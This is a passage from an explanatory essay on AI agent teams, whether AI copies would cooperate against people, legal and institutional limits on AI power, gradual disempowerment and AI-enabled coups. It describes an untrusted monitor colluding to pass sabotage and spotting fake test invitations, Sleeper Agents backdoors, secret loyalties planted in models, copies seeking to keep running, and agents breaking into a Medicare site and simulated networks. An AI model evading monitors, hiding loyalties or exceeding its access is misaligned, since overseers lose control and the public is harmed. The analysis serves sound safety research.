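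Large teams also have to keep track of who is doing what. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents translated the theorem's proof into Lean in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which statements depended on which, so any agent could see what was ready to work on.

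The 1,000 agents mentioned earlier repeated the job in 28.7 hours, with one agent leading 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Connecting the leader to each helper takes only 999 links, compared with 499,500 if every agent had needed to talk to every other.

The second team, with 1,000 agents, finished about nine times faster than the first. It wrote about 19,400 tokens a second in total, only three times the first team's 6,300, so its output did not grow in proportion to the number of agents. The rest of the speedup came from needing a third as much text. The second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. Many of the helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their work.

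Waiting is hard to avoid when some steps depend on others. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest can be split perfectly, 1,000 agents will finish it only about 20 times faster than one, and a million agents would be hardly any faster than 1,000.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents. Messages between agents used up part of the budget, and no agent could see the whole plan. Mistakes spread less in teams where a coordinator checked the work. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve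 more than about 45% of a task.

### Can copies find something new together?

The formula for correlated errors describes voting, and agents that build on one another's work can do much better than it suggests. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. Teams of five that could share their findings solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working separately. Matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. In one game, all 64 agents that tried it alone failed, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

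In a second task, three agents had to write a program that packed irregular pieces into as small a box as possible. One suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most others, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. Another read the description, rebuilt the method and made it fast enough to search thoroughly. The third added that touching the walls should count too. The team beat the previous record and the best of 60 agents working alone.

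The agents in Jha's experiments all settled on the same few ideas, but Park and colleagues required each of their agents to announce a different approach from its teammates before starting. Agents could copy a teammate only after seeing a clearly better result, and they had to keep some variation of their own. Part of the benefit probably came from these rules.

Sharing didn't always help. The gains in the puzzle games came from only four of the 25. When five agents split the budget of one equally, they did worse than a single agent on both games the researchers tried. On a set of computing tasks without a reliable way to measure progress, two agents that communicated did no better than two that didn't.

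Agent teams have been most successful in mathematics, where results can be checked reliably and some problems are worth a large budget. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, so 12 is always 2 × 2 × 3. This can fail in other number systems. If we add the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Each system has a "class group" that measures how badly the rule fails, and in 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how these groups behave on average.

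The proof concerns imaginary quadratic fields, which are number systems built with the square root of a negative number. In each field's class group, some elements have a fifth power equal to the identity (the group's equivalent of 1). The average number of these elements is exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians proved the matching result for third powers in 1971, but nobody had since shown even that the average for fifth powers had an upper limit.

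A system called Cogentic, which coordinates many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof and translated its main theorem into Lean. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and used a second AI system, Aletheia 2. A week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced with no mathematician involved, according to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). One gives the first method of factoring whole numbers that uses no random choices and provably takes less than exponential time.

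So agents that run on the same model can do original work together, at least where a program catches their mistakes. We can't tell from Cogentic's success how much the team added, because a single agent with the same computing budget might have found the same proof more slowly.

### Would copies cooperate?

Copies can work well together on an assigned task without having a common cause against humans. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI because there are more of us?* suggests that copies might cooperate even without communicating, because each knows that the others think as it does. The medieval merchants each gained by cheating a stranger, but a merchant who knew that his partner was an exact copy would expect them both to make the same choice. Either both would be honest and earn 10 coins, or both would cheat and earn nothing, so he would be honest.

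This argument works only if the copies know they are copies and face much the same choice. Copies deployed as agents have different instructions and have read different documents. One copy may be bargaining for a buyer while another bargains for the seller.

Copies with identical aims can still conflict. If each copy wants to keep itself running, they compete for the same chips, whereas copies that all want a certain theorem proved share one goal. Developers can't yet precisely control which kind of aim a model ends up with.

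Experiments suggest that copies don't cooperate automatically. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of agents play a game in which an agent could give points to another, which received double the amount. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became generous over successive generations and earned high scores, though their results varied between runs. Groups of GPT-4o agents gave little. These were much older models playing for points, so the results are weak evidence about whether today's systems would conspire, but they count against the idea that identical weights are enough to produce cooperation.

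Copies that wanted to conspire would also need to recognise each other. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, studied how to use one copy of an untrusted model to check code written by another. The checker might deliberately let the other copy's sabotage through. To discourage this, the researchers proposed mixing in sabotaged code that they had written themselves. A checker that can't tell this code from the other copy's risks being caught whenever it fails to report sabotage. Researchers can also send a model thousands of fake invitations to conspire and see how often it accepts, which nobody can do with a human suspect. But the results will be misleading if the model can tell the fake invitations from real ones.

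Similarity between AI copies is dangerous even if they don't conspire. Suppose a company relies on 100 human guards, each with a 1% chance of betraying it in some unusual situation. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them betray it is practically zero. If the company instead uses 100 copies of one AI system with the same 1% chance, and they all respond identically to that situation, the chance that all of them betray it is 1%.

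## Do human institutions hold AI back or give it power?

Institutions can give an AI system power that it could never have taken for itself. For example, AI guards could betray a company only because the company had given them the job. Institutions can also withhold power, and the law currently withholds most of it from AI systems.

### What can an AI system do in law?

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so a legal person doesn't need a human body or mind. But no country gives AI systems this general status. The European Parliament suggested something like it for advanced robots in 2017, but it never became law. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute in 2022, and a 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government to recognise AI systems, plants or bodies of water as persons.

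Courts have been just as firm in rejecting patent applications from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler that named his AI system as the inventor. The main American appeals court for patents ruled in 2022 that an inventor has to be human, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2023. AI usually can't sit on company boards either. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. In 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" for public contracts, but the decree made Rama responsible for it.

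The law on contracts is more relaxed. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which two computer programs can make a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person has looked at the terms. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

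An AI system can therefore do a lot of business as long as a person or company stands behind it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a company whose rules commit it to do whatever an AI system decides, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. This arrangement might not last, because many states dissolve such a company after 90 days without members. A simpler option for the system would be to find one person who signs whatever it asks. But that person would legally own everything, and if he emptied the bank account, the system couldn't sue him. It would have to keep him loyal with more pay or threats.

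### How did the US government get two models withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models late that day.

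The directive covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it had to switch the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

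Officials sent an order to a company that had a lot to lose by disobeying it, so nobody had to outwit the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

This was an easy case for the government, though, because Anthropic obeyed at once and could cut off its customers' access centrally. The order was about who could use the models, so it didn't test what would happen if a model tried to stay in use.

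An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is much harder to withdraw. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, since a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has also left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

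The government could act quickly in June because officials had so much discretion. Four days earlier, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had criticised President Trump's new executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. By October, the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a de facto licensing system in which it was unclear which models the framework covered. Officials with this much discretion can stop a model in a day and allow it again just as easily, and outsiders will struggle to judge whether they had good reasons.

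### Why do approvals slow a fast actor most?

Most institutions hold people back in a more routine way, by making them wait for permission. Suppose a project takes a human team 300 days of work and needs permits that take another 30. An AI system could do the work faster, but the permits would take just as long:

| Who does the work | Work | Permits | Total | Speed-up over the human team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
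| Human team | 300 days | 30 days | 330 days | |
| AI, 10 times as fast | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 5.5 times |
| AI, 100 times as fast | 3 days | 30 days | 33 days | 10 times |
| AI, 1,000 times as fast | 0.3 days | 30 days | 30.3 days | 10.9 times |

Permits that add 10% to a human team's schedule make the project take eleven times as long as it would without them for an AI that works 100 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, it can't finish the project more than 11 times as fast as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who make a similar argument. They expect AI to transform the economy slowly because even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

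Approval requirements restrain only those who seek approval. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website didn't apply for access. Officials can also fall behind. If an office can properly examine 20 applications a month and AI-run companies send it 200, the backlog grows by 180 a month. The office can make everyone wait, approve applications without reading them, or have AI review applications from companies that are themselves run by AI.

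A fast actor also loses more by waiting, so its owners have a stronger reason to lobby against rules that delay it. A month's delay matters little to a company that takes a year to develop a product, but a great deal to one that could have developed ten in that month. Governments also face pressure to loosen such rules. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI would push both towards weaker safety rules, and they quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". An approval process may therefore be easiest to abolish when it is slowing AI the most.

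### How does Utah hand over authority?

Utah has barred AI systems from being legal persons, but since October 2026 it has let one prescribe medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

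Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

This is a sensible way to build trust. If doctors find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, they can be equally confident that it is below about 0.6%. But a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases. That is probably good enough for acne creams, but it would not be for chemotherapy, or for a system that might behave differently once doctors stopped checking every case.

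The system hasn't gained much power, because it can't add a drug to its own list and Utah can end the trial. But authority gets harder to take back as people come to rely on it. If clinics hired fewer doctors because AI systems were doing the prescribing, a state that switched the systems off would leave patients without treatment.

Private companies can hand over authority to AI without asking anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. He is probably right, so such grants of authority are easy to overlook. No single one looks like a transfer of power, and the worry is that they could add up to one.

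### Could AI-run firms win by ordinary competition?

Patel expects fully automated firms, where AI systems make nearly all the decisions and do nearly all the work, to outcompete the rest. If the automated firms are cheaper and faster, customers will choose them and investors will fund them. They could then end up with most of the economy without anyone breaking a law.

The shops that AI agents have run so far, one of which ended up in debt, show that this is still far off. But the agents are improving, and the argument holds if they eventually get good enough. After that, the speed of the change would depend on growth rates. If AI-run firms start with 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year while everything else grows by 3%, they will have half of it after about 30 years. If they grow by 50% a year, it will take about 12 years. Governments would have time to tax them or break them up if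 they wanted to.

Even if AI makes firms rich, it is harder to show that AI itself would gain power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that AI systems will mostly not receive wages, because they don't need pay to do what they were trained to do. Their owners will sell the work and keep the money. Grace also notes that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply to corporations almost word for word. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control.

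This is a good reason to doubt that AI-run firms would be a disaster just because they were large and clever. But people can control corporations partly because corporations consist of people. An employee can refuse to falsify a safety report, or take it to a newspaper. Grace mentions this reply and says that anyone who relies on it has to make it part of the argument. It applies well to AI-run firms, because replacing the employees removes this restraint. Shareholders could still vote to replace the management, but they would have to base that vote on accounts the AI systems had prepared, and after a few years nobody else might know how to run the business.

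### What happens when nobody needs human labour?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore them completely. Companies need workers, and customers with earnings to spend. If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and votes and laws may not be enough to keep institutions working for people, even if no AI system seeks power.

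Kulveit and colleagues think the losses of human influence would reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to agree. AI systems could also come to produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want.

The claim that people lose influence when nobody needs their work is questionable. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies avoid upsetting them because they vote. A defender of the claim could answer that votes matter only while officials and soldiers respect the result, and that so far these officials and soldiers have been humans with parents of their own, which gives them a reason to care about pensioners.

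Oil states are a better test, because a government with enough oil can fund itself without taxing its citizens much. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared countries and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that becoming more reliant on oil and minerals generally didn't make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less. But we can't learn from oil states whether they could survive if a government didn't need its citizens at all, because even Kuwait needs people to pump the oil and protect its rulers.

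The argument also assumes that people wouldn't stop the process once they noticed it. They would have plenty of warning, because the losses would be gradual and many voters would lose their jobs while they still had political influence. But a country that kept people in charge of its firms and army might fall behind one that didn't, so each country might carry on even if all of them would rather stop. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but how likely it is depends on whether governments can agree on limits while they still depend on their citizens.

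### Could a small group use AI to seize a state?

A sudden seizure of power would leave less time to react. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can overthrow a government alone. Plotters need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted the decree down within hours. The court that later removed Yoon from office said the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police carried out his orders half-heartedly.

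AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might obey wholeheartedly. Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could replace people with systems loyal to him personally. They also worry that someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, and that this loyalty would spread wherever customers used the model. Or a small group could keep far better AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover and develop weapons.

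Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of giving it away, a plot involving 500 people will stay secret less than 1% of the time, compared with 90% for a plot involving ten.

Doing without soldiers is the least plausible step today. Armies use many drones, but people still operate, repair and supply most of them, and robots are far from being able to occupy a city. Secret loyalties in AI models are closer to being possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. But responding to a date is much simpler than recognising, in unforeseen situations, what would help a particular person take over a country.

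Competing companies have usually been only months behind one another, so exclusive access to the best models has rarely lasted long. A government could create a larger gap. In June, American officials decided by nationality who could use two of the world's best models, and a government with that power could try to reserve such models for itself.

If a coup of this kind succeeded, people would hold the power, at least at first. But a ruler whose army and civil service were AI systems would depend on them completely. Roman emperors had a similar problem with their bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard, who murdered one emperor in AD 193 and auctioned off his throne.

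### Can people with AI tools keep up?

All three routes assume that AI systems become much better than people at running things. Grace thinks this comparison leaves out the tools people will have. An AI agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools as good as the agents, the agents may never get far ahead.

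Grace accepts that agents would keep some advantages. There might be no way to make an equally good tool that isn't an agent, and an agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step. An agent also doesn't lose time passing work back and forth, just as someone who can multiply in their head doesn't have to find a calculator. But saving this time matters mostly for quick, small tasks, since taking ten seconds to get a calculator doesn't make a decision about a mortgage any worse.

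Grace also doubts that one AI system somewhat cleverer than a person could overtake a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. People also have a reason to prefer a human with tools to an AI agent that would do slightly better, because they can't easily check the agent's goals.

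This was a strong argument in 2022, but the evidence since then is mixed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 fits the argument well, since Alpöge guided the work for months. But a week before the Cohen–Lenstra proof, Google's agents produced six papers with no mathematician involved, which does not fit. Chess may show where this leads. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, but today a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes its play worse. Grace allowed for such an exception, since if the best people can solve problems only up to a certain difficulty, a system slightly better than the best person can solve something that all of humanity couldn't.

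If the tools and the agents are the same models, people would be relying on copies of a system to protect them from that system. The tools would have to be trustworthy as well as capable, and if developers knew how to ensure that, they could make the agents trustworthy too.

### Can people limit power without limiting capability?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can build very capable systems and still control how much power those systems have. Companies already do this with employees and software by giving each only the access its job requires, keeping records of what it does, and automatically cutting off its access when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI in this way.

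They also think companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because a system nobody can control isn't much use. Their best example is driverless cars. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless taxis in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Its owner later closed the taxi business, while Waymo, which was more careful, expanded.

They are right in principle, as the jailed engineer shows, but the separation fails if an AI can use its capabilities to gain access it wasn't given, for example by breaking into computers. The newest OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, so restrictions that would have held back an older model may not hold back these. Commercial pressure is also weaker when failures are hard to see. The Cruise accident drew wide attention, but a company might never notice that its AI system had gained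 slightly more access than it needed.

If limits on power were already the main thing holding AI back, we would expect outside reviewers to credit them. Anthropic publishes assessments of the danger from its own models, and rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". In its discussion of that risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

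METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

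The review was fairly quick and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review still counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They could reply that better safeguards are possible, which the review doesn't rule out. But if limited capability is the main protection, each more capable model will reduce overall protection unless safeguards improve at least as fast.

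It is also getting harder to tell how much of that protection is left. Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate AI research have saturated, according to rud.is, so they no longer measure how much better a new model is. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
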